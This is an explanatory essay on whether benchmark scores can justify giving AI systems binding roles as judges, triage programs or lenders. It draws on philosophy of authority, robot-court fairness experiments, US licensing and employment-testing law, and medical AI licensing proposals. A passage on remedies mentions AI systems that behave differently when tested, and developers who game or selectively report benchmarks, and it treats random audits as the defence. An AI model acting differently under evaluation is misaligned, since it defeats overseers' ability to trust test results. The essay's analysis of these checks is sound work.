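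The dispute matters a great deal for whether selling loans made lenders careless, but much less for AI cutoffs, because on either account lenders examined people above the line less carefully. A score of 620 was more informative when lenders combined it with their own checks than when it replaced some of those checks. Even without gaming by developers, the same thing could happen at a hospital if its staff stopped asking questions about any program that scored above 90%. This is closest to the causal variant, since the cutoff itself changed the relationship between the score and the outcome.

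### From leaderboards to licensing tests

The AI studies in this area examined public benchmarks and leaderboards, where a high score brings publicity and customers. None of them examined a test used to grant a system a role, so the claim that developers would also work to raise a licensing score is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The size of the effect is much less clear. A license to treat patients could be worth far more than first place on a website, so developers would have more reason to chase it. Koyejo adds that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can try a system out before committing to it, while a regulator often has to rely on standardized evidence beforehand, and developers optimize against whatever standard the regulator writes into the rule. But a regulator can also limit attempts and punish a company that lies about them, which the people running a leaderboard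 usually can't do. The IDx-DR trial kept the company away from its system until the trial ended, which ruled out most of what happened on Chatbot Arena.

### Which remedies address which problem

Questions that developers haven't seen are the best protection against contamination, and so against the most direct adversarial tactics. They also remove the selection effect if the institution retests the winner, because luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second. Unseen questions in a familiar format don't correct for practice with that format, and a hidden test loses its protection if developers can submit to it repeatedly. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence against secrecy, since only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private and saturation isn't the same as leakage.

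Publishing only the good results is another adversarial tactic, and an independent tester can prevent it only if it records every attempt. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish all scores permanently and suggest limiting each company to about three versions at a time. If a licensing board knows that a developer tried 20 versions, it can also correct for the regressional effect by raising the cutoff or requiring a longer test. A flawed scoring program will produce flawed scores even when an independent tester runs it, so someone has to attack the program before a role depends on the score.

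Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. This makes comparisons fairer when some developers have prepared their models more than others, a problem that is partly causal and partly adversarial. The method requires access to the models themselves, which companies may refuse. It also raises scores, so a board would have to reset its cutoff using systems that had all practiced.

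When image-recognition systems were scored again in the ImageNet retest, every system's score fell, but their ranking barely changed. Some researchers cite the stable ranking to argue that heavy reuse of a test does less harm than Goodhart's law suggests. However, a cutoff depends on the scores, and the retest doesn't show whether rankings stay stable when systems exploit the scoring.

Random audits of a system's real decisions address the extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law, because reviewers judge the work directly instead of relying on the score. They are also the best remedy for a system that behaves differently during tests, as long as it can't tell which cases reviewers will check. Developers may start to optimize for the audits too, but the most reliable way to do well on a random sample of real cases is to handle real cases well. If a triage program gets 10% of cases wrong,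 a review of 1,000 randomly chosen cases would estimate that rate to within about 2 points. However, the program has to make those decisions before reviewers can audit them, so any errors they find will already have affected patients.

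## Whether competence gives a right to decide

Suppose random audits over several years confirm that a system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, and everyone accepts how the auditors count mistakes. The first five premises then hold for that system. The sixth is that it may therefore make decisions that bind people. More test results can't establish this, because they only show how well the system decides.

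### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. Commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. When a state orders people to pay a tax, it has authority if the order gives them a duty to pay, and it acts legitimately if it is morally permitted to jail those who refuse. A state can be able to jail people without having authority or legitimacy.

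Estlund argues that authority doesn't follow from knowing best. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know far better than a patient whether to operate, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

The inference would work with an extra premise, such as that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argues that this premise is implausible because whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would then depend only on whether Catholicism was correct. He proposes instead that expertise can justify power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including some mistaken ones. Someone who thinks their own race should rule the others doesn't have a reasonable point of view in this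 sense, so their objection has no weight.

Accuracy still matters on this account. A coin flip gives everyone equal influence over the result, since no one has any, but hardly anyone would accept it in place of an election. Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes a prisoner is innocent shouldn't open the cell, and within limits this holds even if the jury was wrong. The verdict binds the jailer because it came from a proper procedure, and the procedure deserves that respect partly because it tends to convict only the guilty.

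Estlund's critics doubt that democracy has a better answer to his question. The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already accepted, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in an article that Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, tries to avoid the fallacy of inferring authority from expertise. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, not that expertise entitles them to it. His principle would justify using a cutoff to exclude bad judges or bad systems, but passing the cutoff wouldn't entitle a system to the role.

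Estlund also objects that rule by experts puts some people permanently under the rule of others, whereas a minority under majority rule loses only particular votes. Landa and Pevnick (2019) reply that even if this defends direct democracy well, representative democracy shouldn't be treated as the same thing. Courts are even further from direct democracy, since a litigant can't outvote a human judge either.

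On Estlund's view, a perfect score gives a machine no right to decide, but it can be part of a justification. Nearly everyone accepts that pitch-tracking systems are accurate, so a claim to expertise in calling strikes could meet his condition. A perfect score on a sentencing exam probably couldn't, because reasonable people disagree about the answer key. If a legislature gave a machine a judge's powers by law, the machine's authority would come from that law, as a human judge's does, and its score would only be the legislature's reason for choosing it. Volokh comes close to this position when he says that such a dramatic change should have supermajority support.

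### Raz on authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives competence a much larger role. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks why anyone should submit to another's will. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority can help people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two conditions:

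- The normal justification thesis: people do better at following the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority's directives than if they try to work out what those reasons require.
- The independence condition: on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

People with diabetes, for example, have reason to protect their sight. If they do this better by following a screening system's instructions than by judging for themselves, the system meets the first condition. A program that chose better spouses for people than they choose for themselves would also meet the first condition but would probably fail the second.

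Raz also holds that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it was based on, instead of being one more reason to weigh against them. A calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose a driver is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a system about 99%, and that they err independently. They will disagree on

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 10.8%

of the questions, and the system will be right in about 92% of those disagreements. If the driver follows the system only when they agree, the driver is still right only 90% of the time. The driver gains the system's accuracy only by following it despite disagreeing.

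Raz adds that the two conditions aren't always sufficient, since other moral considerations may also matter. He also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority meets the conditions, so a vendor's secret test result wouldn't be enough, however accurate the system was. Placani doubts that people can usually satisfy this requirement. Meeting the first condition may show only that it's sensible to act as if the authority were legitimate. People may also have no way to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves.

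Other critics think Raz's test justifies too much. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the test doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, his objection is that the test gives no grounds for denying legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. Raz considers whether political authority also needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership in a community.

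A perfect score does much more to justify a machine's authority on Raz's view than on Estlund's, but only if the score measures success at what the affected people have reason to do. Patients in a waiting room have reason to let the sickest go first, and a perfect triage program would help them do that. A perfect predictor of default mainly serves the lender. It may spare some applicants a loan they couldn't repay, but that isn't why the lender refuses them. The machine's authority also covers only the questions on which it does better than the person it directs, so a perfect record on parking disputes is no reason to obey it on anything else.

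### A more accurate system without reasons or appeals

Suppose one court uses a system that is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons and allows no appeal. Another has a judge who is right 90% of the time, gives reasons and allows appeals. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 10 mistakes and the judge makes 100. Appeals would have to correct 90 of the judge's mistakes, without adding new ones, for the judge's court to be as accurate as the system.

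For parking fines, the system is clearly better. If each of the 1,000 drivers contests a $60 ticket, the judge's 90 additional mistakes are worth only $5,400, but hearings at $50 each would cost $50,000. Few drivers would want to spend a morning in court for a slightly better chance of getting an explanation. Raz's conditions are also easy to meet, since drivers have reason to pay when they broke the rule and little reason to insist on deciding for themselves. Drivers who don't know what the violation was can't avoid repeating it, but a line on the ticket could tell them.

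The case is much harder if the court decides whether people go to prison. The argument for the system is stronger than it was for parking fines, because some of the judge's additional mistakes put innocent people in prison. A defender of the judge has to explain to those people why receiving reasons was worth the additional mistakes. But the objections to the system are stronger too. Because there are no appeals, the innocent people it convicts can't get out even if somebody else confesses. An audit could detect a rise in its error rate from 1% to 5%, but nobody could use the audit to free a particular prisoner.

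The 99% figure also means different things for guilt and for punishment. Whether someone robbed a bank has a correct answer, even if the court doesn't know it, but there may be no answer that reasonable people accept about whether the robber deserves five years or eight. For punishment, "right 99% of the time" might just mean that the system agreed with a particular panel. Estlund's objection is therefore much stronger for sentencing than for guilt.

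The lack of an appeal seems worse than the lack of reasons. Juries usually give no reasons for a verdict, and Estlund still thinks their verdicts bind people. But defendants can present their case to the jury and appeal a conviction. A court could add a human appeal to the system and keep most of its accuracy if it limited appeals to new evidence or identifiable errors. If the 90% judge decided every appealed case from scratch, accuracy in those cases would fall to 90%. The original choice is therefore a dilemma only if something prevents the court from adding appeals and reasons to the accurate system.

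A loan refusal is different because it doesn't command the applicant to do anything. The lender decides what to do with its own money, and may prefer an unexplained prediction that is right 99% of the time to a loan officer's explained one that is right 90%. The applicant still has a practical need for reasons. Someone refused because another person's debt was on their record can get the record corrected only after learning that the debt was the cause.

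### What a role may require besides accuracy

A role may require the decision-maker to hear the people affected. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses two legal theorists who think a hearing has value beyond improving the result. Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because the affected party takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron sees such procedures as a way to respect people as having their own views on how the law applies to them. The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges compute instead of deliberating, so they can't reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to an argument.

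A right to decide may also require reasons of a particular kind. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts every word of a human judge's decision from statistical patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can only cite patterns of words, which don't justify making him pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a court needs the right rationale as well as the right result, and that AI judges can't supply that rationale because they too rely on correlations. This objection would apply even to an AI judge with a perfect benchmark score.

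Volokh answers that human judges often don't know why they reached a decision either. They react to a witness or an argument, then offer an explanation they hope will persuade. He accepts that a machine can't be sincere, but asks only that it give reasons that support its ruling. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman point out in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that such reasons may not describe how the program reached its result. This matters more to people who want to know how the program will treat their own case than to an appeals court, which can test whether the stated reasons justify the ruling, whatever produced them. Researchers could partly check whether the reasons describe the program's process by changing a fact the reasons depend on and seeing whether the ruling changes.

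Somebody should also have to answer for a bad decision. Officials can question a judge about misconduct and sometimes remove the judge from office. They can switch a program off, but that doesn't hold anyone responsible. *The Nature of Authority* defends a theory on which only personal beings can issue authoritative directives. If that is right and machines aren't personal beings, a program's ruling could bind people only if a person or institution adopted it as their own directive, and whoever adopted it could then answer for it.

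Some judges also change the law, because later courts follow their rulings. This is a problem for the idea that a good enough measuring instrument could replace a judge. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) criticize proposals to make judges more objective by using language models as evidence of what ordinary people take a legal text to mean. They argue that applying legal terms always involves value judgments, and that crowdsourcing the meaning of the law through a model has no democratic legitimacy. They are criticizing an advisory use, but the objection would be stronger if a model's own interpretation became binding precedent. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to change the law's values more gradually, by encouraging "codified justice", which favors standardization, over "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment.

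A last possible requirement is that judges live under the rules they apply. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a liberal democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same process and its effects. A program that sends someone to prison couldn't become a defendant itself, as a human judge could. Human judges only partly meet this requirement. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a wealthy judge is unlikely to face eviction. The argument is strongest for criminal law, which applies to nearly everyone.

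Volokh would handle mercy and compassion by testing for them. If people want merciful judgments, a panel can grade opinions for mercy, and the machine that scores best gives them what they want. This is a good reply to anyone who fears that machines will be harsh. It doesn't answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because they care about who makes the decision, and a panel can't determine that from an opinion. Since Volokh judges a program by its output, he would see little loss in replacing a judge's oath and sense of responsibility with something that works better.

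He takes public respect more seriously. A machine lacks a judge's robes and confident manner, and he suspects that a robot with human expressions would alienate people. Losing litigants may also find a machine's sympathy hollow. But they needn't fear that the machine is friends with the other side's lawyer or wants to be reelected, so he thinks it might eventually be more credible than a human judge.

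### The robot court experiments

Chen and colleagues tested how fair people think such a judge would be. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 adults to match the US population on age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one story about John Smith, who either sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, asked for bail on a drug charge, or awaited his sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. They described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent. When an algorithm decided, the hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could see how much each factor mattered. The flowchart showed how the decision-maker reached the result but didn't give a legal justification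 for it.

In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. Participants in both experiments rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows the average effect of each change.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
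| The decision is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, the benefits of a hearing and an interpretable decision add up to 0.582, almost exactly the penalty for using an algorithm, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But both features also improved the ratings of human judges, so participants still rated the algorithm less fair than a human who offered the same procedure.

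In the larger experiment, a hearing did not help the algorithm and the human judge to significantly different degrees, although The Nation's objection would suggest that a hearing before a machine is worth little to people. In the first experiment, the fairness gap also did not differ significantly between the camera dispute and the manslaughter sentence, even though sentencing involves moral judgment and up to ten additional years in prison.

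Chen and colleagues then estimated what caused the gap. Lower confidence in the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29.3% of it, and doubts about whether it had considered all the facts for 27.3%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and the feeling that he lacked a voice for only 2.0%. If these estimates are right, strong evidence of accuracy might close part of the gap. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't verify, because the experiment didn't randomly vary these beliefs. The participants were also all American, and they read about someone else's case instead of losing their own.

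A court can also seem fair without being legitimate. Chen and colleagues warn that a court could hold long hearings that never affect the result, or give soothing but false explanations. Either might raise its fairness ratings while making the court worse. A survey also counts the opinions of people whose objections Estlund would disregard. The ratings are still useful, because people who think a court is unfair may be less willing to obey it.

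### Public offices and private roles

A judge's ruling binds people who never agreed to that judge, and the state enforces it. Many private roles rest on consent or ownership instead, which makes it easier to answer Estlund's question about what gives the competent a right to decide. Two companies can agree to let a program arbitrate their dispute, a patient can agree to follow a program's advice, and a lender can let a program choose who gets its money. In these roles, a high score may be a good enough reason to choose the program, because the right to decide comes from someone who already had it.

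Consent has limits. Estlund notes that agreement under a threat of death has no moral force, and that nobody can consent to something without realizing it. Emergency patients who think a nurse is placing them in the queue haven't agreed to let a program do it, and unconscious patients can't agree to anything. The program also affects everyone else who is waiting, so one patient's consent isn't enough. In a public hospital, the program looks much more like a public office than a private adviser.

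Owning money gives a lender a say over how it is lent, but not a right to refuse people because of their race. If every lender uses the same program, refusals also become harder to defend as each lender's private choice. Ownership doesn't entitle a lender's program to settle a dispute over whether a borrower has defaulted and then order the borrower out of the house. Those decisions use the state's power, so the program would need the same kind of authority as a judge.

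## How the law uses tests to license people

Doctors, lawyers and schoolteachers also get their authority from the law, and nearly all of them have to pass a test first. A candidate who falls one point short fails. But a passing score is only one of several things a state requires for a license.

### What a license requires besides a passing score

To practice medicine in the United States, a candidate normally must graduate from an accredited medical school, pass every step of the national licensing exam and complete at least one year of supervised hospital training. Some states require two or three years. The state medical board also checks the candidate's record for criminal convictions and discipline elsewhere, and it can suspend or revoke the license later. Lawyers usually need a law degree, passing scores on the bar exam and a separate ethics exam, and approval from a committee that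 reviews their character. Few states require supervised practice, so a new lawyer can often represent clients alone immediately. A court can disbar a lawyer for misconduct.

The other requirements cover what an exam tests badly or not at all. A senior doctor can watch a trainee interview a confused patient, and a character committee can find out that an applicant stole from an employer. These checks also make the exam score more informative, because teachers and supervisors have observed most candidates for years and turned away some who were unfit.

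A few states license some lawyers without a bar exam. Wisconsin exempts graduates of its two law schools. Since 2024, Oregon has let law graduates qualify through 675 hours of supervised legal work and a portfolio that examiners grade. These lawyers still face the character review and can lose their licenses.

States also disagree about what score is good enough. In 2025, passing scores on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most states used, ranged from 260 out of 400 in Minnesota to 270 in Texas, with New York at 266. A candidate who scored 265 could therefore qualify in Minnesota but not in New York or Texas. The exam covers general legal principles, so differences in local law don't explain the gap. The states have made different choices about how many weak candidates to admit and how many competent ones to turn away.

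California lowered the cutoff on its own bar exam from 1,440 to 1,390 out of 2,000 in 2020. The state's supreme court later let people who had scored between those numbers in the previous five years get a license after 300 hours of supervised practice, which in effect made up for as many as 50 points.

### The constitutional test for licensing

States have this much freedom because the Constitution puts only a weak limit on license requirements. New Mexico refused to let Rudolph Schware take its bar exam because he had used aliases, been arrested several times and belonged to the Communist Party, all more than a decade earlier. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the US Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that a state may demand high standards but that any requirement must have "a rational connection with the applicant's fitness or capacity to practice law". Such old conduct didn't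 show that he was unfit in the 1950s.

*Schware* concerned character, but courts have applied a similar standard to exam scores. In *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975), Black applicants challenged Georgia's bar exam, which had a passing score of 70. A federal appeals court upheld the cutoff as the examiners' judgment of minimal competence, without requiring a study that linked scores to legal work. Most licensing exams can meet this standard because they are clearly related to the occupation, as a bar exam is to practicing law.

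### The stricter test for employers

Employers face more demanding rules under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school education or passing scores on general tests for certain jobs. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Workers hired before these requirements existed did the same jobs well without meeting them. The Supreme Court held that neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and that both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The company was liable even without intent to discriminate, under what lawyers call disparate impact.

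Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court rejected a paper mill's attempt to prove that its tests were related to the job. Shortly before trial, the mill had hired an expert to compare workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. The scores tracked the ratings in some jobs but not in others, and nobody could tell exactly what the supervisors had been rating. The workers in the study were experienced and white, while the people who would take the tests were mostly younger and inexperienced, and many weren't white.

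A federal appeals court turned these principles into five requirements in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a case about New York City's police exam. As Judge Wood (2015), in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al*, sets them out:

1. The designers must analyze the job properly.
2. They must construct the test with reasonable competence.
3. The content of the test must relate to the content of the job.
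4. The content must also be representative of the job, which means that it covers important parts and doesn't overemphasize minor ones.
5. The scoring system must usefully select the people who can do the job better.

The police exam failed because of its scoring. The city had counted down from the top score until it had enough recruits and set the cutoff there, so the passing score depended on the number of vacancies rather than on how well an officer has to perform.

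Title VII mainly binds employers, who have to defend a test in this way only if it disproportionately excludes a group. A state board that licenses people it doesn't employ usually has to meet only the constitutional standard. The same exam can therefore be lawful when a state requires it for a license and unlawful when an employer relies on it.

### Three New York teacher tests

In 1993 New York began phasing in the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST) for teachers. According to the Second Circuit's 2006 ruling in *Gulino v. New York State Education Department*, a candidate had to average 200 points over five sections. That meant answering about two-thirds of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scoring 3 out of 5 on an essay, although a strong section could make up for a weak one. Candidates also had to pass separate tests of teaching methods and subject knowledge.

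Many New York City teachers lost their licenses after failing an earlier state test, but the city was so short of teachers that it kept them in their jobs as substitutes. In 1996 Black and Latino teachers sued both the state education department and the city's school board, which had to hire state-certified teachers.

After a five-month trial, a judge ruled for the state and the city in 2003. She found that they had not formally validated the LAST, but she considered it job-related because educators valued essay writing, the essay counted heavily, and most of the plaintiffs would have passed without it. The Second Circuit found legal and factual errors and sent the case back. It also held that the school board, but not the state, was the teachers' employer under Title VII, so the board remained a defendant even though it hadn't designed the test.

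Wood then ruled in 2012 that the state and its contractor hadn't properly validated the first version of the LAST. In June 2015 she reached the same conclusion about the second version, which the state had used from 2004 to 2014. Its designers had worked mainly from the liberal arts courses that New York colleges required and their syllabi, rather than from evidence of what teachers do on the job. The company that developed the test said it had also used materials about the job, but the court never received them.

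Two months later, Wood upheld a successor, the Academic Literacy Skills Test (ALST), which covered reading and writing about texts. Its designers had based it on the state's new teaching standards and the Common Core, a detailed list of what students should learn. Every teacher, including math and art teachers, had to teach the literacy skills on that list. Wood reasoned that a test of skills teachers must teach is inherently related to the job.

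The designers also had evidence about teachers' daily work. They compiled 105 teaching tasks, and 1,655 teachers rated how important each task was and how often they did it. Based on these ratings, 34 tasks counted as critical. A panel of nine educators judged that 20 of these required reading and 20 required writing about texts. To set the cutoff, 18 educators used a version of the Angoff method. The state's education commissioner then made the final choice, and Wood accepted the procedure as standard.

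So the tests differed mainly in the designers' evidence about the job, not in the difficulty of the questions or the height of the cutoff. Normally, much of this evidence has to come from people who do the job. Wood made an exception because working teachers couldn't yet describe the new job. New York had just redefined teaching as part of reforms that won the state nearly $700 million in federal money. She warned that the situation might be unique.

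The successor test also came close to failing. James Outtz, the court's own expert, concluded that it wasn't properly validated either, and Wood agreed with many of his criticisms. None of the 18 educators who helped set the passing score was Latino. The panel of nine had connected tasks to "reading" and "writing" in general, not to the specific skills on the test. Wood thought those categories were about as vague as "thinking". She excused these flaws because the state's written standards made up for them.

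Her opinion cites no evidence that people who passed the ALST taught better than people who failed. The state showed that it had good reasons for the test's content and a reasonable procedure for choosing the cutoff, which is weaker than showing that scores predict good teaching. The state dropped the ALST in 2017.

### The Uniform Guidelines

Courts in such cases have relied heavily on the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly. Under these rules, an employer generally has to validate a test if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 75%, so the employer generally has to validate the test. The Guidelines cover licensing only to the extent that federal employment discrimination law does.

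A cutoff should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". An employer may use a higher cutoff if it ranks applicants on a properly validated test and those below the higher cutoff would have little chance of being hired anyway. It should also consider how many more members of each group the higher cutoff excludes.

The Code of Federal Regulations also states that evidence good enough for a pass-fail test may not be good enough for ranking people by score. Choosing an applicant who scored 91 over one who scored 90 makes sense only if a single point predicts better work. A test that can't make such fine distinctions may still separate people who are clearly competent from those who clearly aren't. The Guidelines need not conflict with the ImageNet result, in which a benchmark ranked systems well even though its scores were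 too high, because they address a different problem.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make decisions by race to avoid them. The main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII by doing so.

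The lawyers also object to the cost and complexity of validation. A study that links scores to job performance requires 34 "essential" items of documentation, which they say a typical employer can't understand. They argue that employers may presume tests are job-related, and that only an irrational or arbitrary requirement can create liability. Unequal results would matter mainly as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. This would bring the standard for employers close to the rational connection required in *Schware*.

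The opposing argument, which begins with *Griggs*, is that a requirement can keep people out of jobs they could do well even if nobody meant to discriminate, and that intent is hard to prove. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the lower courts had found no such intent, and the Supreme Court still ruled for the workers because of the requirements' consequences. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office's opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can disagree with it.

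The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the Guidelines also gave employers an accepted method for proving that a test was job-related. If the Guidelines disappear, private plaintiffs and states could still challenge a test, but employers would have no official method to follow. Courts might continue to use the same validation principles, which reflect decades of research and Supreme Court precedent.

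Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM still requires hiring tests to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis, so federal agencies must continue to do much of what *Guardians* requires.

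The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue its own rescission of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the commission sent the proposal to the White House for review. As of early December, the commission doesn't appear to have issued the final rule. When it does, the rescission won't change Title VII or other agencies' copies of the Guidelines.

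### Professional testing standards

Three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which isn't law, though courts often consult it. Under the *Standards*, the designers of any test with a cutoff should document how and why they chose it, and report the size of the measurement error near it. If experts set the cutoff by judging questions, the procedure should let them make good use of their experience. Where feasible, the designers should also use data on how scores relate to relevant outcomes.

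The *Standards* have a stricter rule for licensing and certification. The passing score should depend on the knowledge and skills the occupation requires, and boards shouldn't adjust it to control how many people pass. Examiners who changed methods to pass more candidates, as the landscape architecture committee did, would violate this rule today. Under the rule, an employer with ten vacancies can still hire the ten best applicants if it can justify ranking them.

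The best-known warning against relying on a single score applies to education, where a decision with a major effect on a student, such as whether they graduate, should also take other relevant information into account. The warning doesn't prevent a licensing board from failing someone because of one exam, but the reason for it still applies, since any score contains some error and leaves something out. Boards deal with this by letting candidates retake the exam and by adding requirements that a high score can't replace.

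Licensing boards also have less evidence about outcomes than an employer might. People who fail don't practice, so a board can't find out how well they would have done. This is one reason boards rely mostly on evidence that the exam covers the right content.

### What carries over to AI

These rules protect candidates as well as the public. Someone who fails a licensing exam may lose a career they have spent years preparing for, so a state needs a reason to exclude them, and an employer may have to prove its reason. An AI system has no career to lose and no claim under Title VII. Its developer loses money and may have some legal protection against arbitrary treatment, but that is a much weaker objection than a human candidate's. An institution can therefore set a higher cutoff for AI than for people, or demand much more evidence, without being unfair to the system. The institution still has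 to consider patients who would have been better off with a system it rejected.

People affected by a system's decisions can bring legal claims. If an employer uses a program to screen job applicants, the program is a selection procedure, and rejected applicants can challenge it under Title VII much as they could challenge a written test. The program's benchmark score wouldn't decide the case, because a court would consider whether the program's reasons for rejecting people relate to the job.

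The *Guardians* requirements are a good guide to choosing an AI benchmark even where no law imposes them. A hospital could list what triage nurses do, ask them which tasks are critical, and check how many of those tasks the benchmark covers. If it covered 20 of 34, the hospital would need other evidence about the remaining 14. New York had other tests for the parts of teaching that the ALST left out, but an institution that relies on one score has none. Choosing a medical exam because it already exists would repeat the mistake behind the second LAST, whose designers worked from what students learn instead of what the job requires.

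The problem in *Albemarle* is more serious for machines. The paper mill validated its tests on experienced workers and then used them on young applicants, but both groups were human. Even a licensing board with good evidence that its exam works for doctors would have to validate it again on AI systems.

The New York litigation also shows the risk of relying on somebody else's test. As far as Wood knew, the school board had no information about how the state validated the LAST until the lawsuit. Refusing to use the test might have cost the city about $7.5 billion a year in education funding, yet the board was the only party left to compensate the teachers. A hospital that trusts a vendor's or regulator's benchmark could also end up responsible for a test it never checked, so it should ask for the validation records before giving the system a role.

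The parts of a professional license other than the exam are harder to apply to AI. A doctor who finishes supervised training is the same person who then treats patients, but a developer may replace an AI system soon after its trial period. The threat of discipline works partly because doctors fear losing their livelihoods, whereas for AI the penalty has to fall on the developer or the hospital. Withdrawing an AI system can also stop every copy at once, unlike revoking one doctor's license, so hospitals would need enough nurses and doctors to take over its work.

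## How AI systems are admitted to courts, clinics and lending

Hardly any rules for AI in medicine, courts and lending admit a system on a test score alone. Most treat the score as a first requirement, or require several measurements while the system is in use and people are checking it. Medicine has the most detailed schemes, though some are only proposals.

### Proposals to license medical AI

Under the scheme that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in April 2026, a system that reaches the human median on the US medical licensing exam qualifies only to start supervised work. Bergman's example, in an interview with Penn LDI, is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The system would see a set number of patients there while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a license for that setting and a limited list of tasks. For example, it could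 ask patients about their medical history and suggest what to do next, but a clinician would still have to approve any prescription. After a year or two, the system would lose its license unless the regulator renewed it.

The exam probably wouldn't exclude many leading systems. Of the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on questions from it, ten did at least as well as human experts. Nearly all of the useful evidence would therefore come from the supervised cases, so the scheme depends on how many cases a system must handle and how well it must do on them. Bergman proposes that a new federal office set these standards, with help from specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programs.

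Bressman and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2025, which a table from Penn LDI compares with the licensing of doctors. An AI system would take "AI national board examinations" and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Each hospital would decide which of the licensed tasks to allow, and could switch the AI off if it failed to meet the hospital's own thresholds. The developer would run updated benchmarks and report clinical results every year. A licensing board could put an AI system on probation or revoke its license, and would keep a public list of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, and the developer would be liable for systems that worked more independently.

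The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures whose categories of AI match those in the Iowa bill. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has nearly identical wording. The Cicero bill would give a new system a provisional license for at least two years, unless the state agreed to upgrade it sooner. For a full license, the system would have to meet published benchmarks at least as high as the performance of a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same specialty. This may be a lower bar than Bergman's, since a provider can be below the median and still be prudent. But the benchmarks may cover much more than an exam, including rates of each type of error, results for subgroups of patients and outcomes in real use. The company would also need malpractice insurance, a bond of at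 least $50,000 and a physician as medical director.

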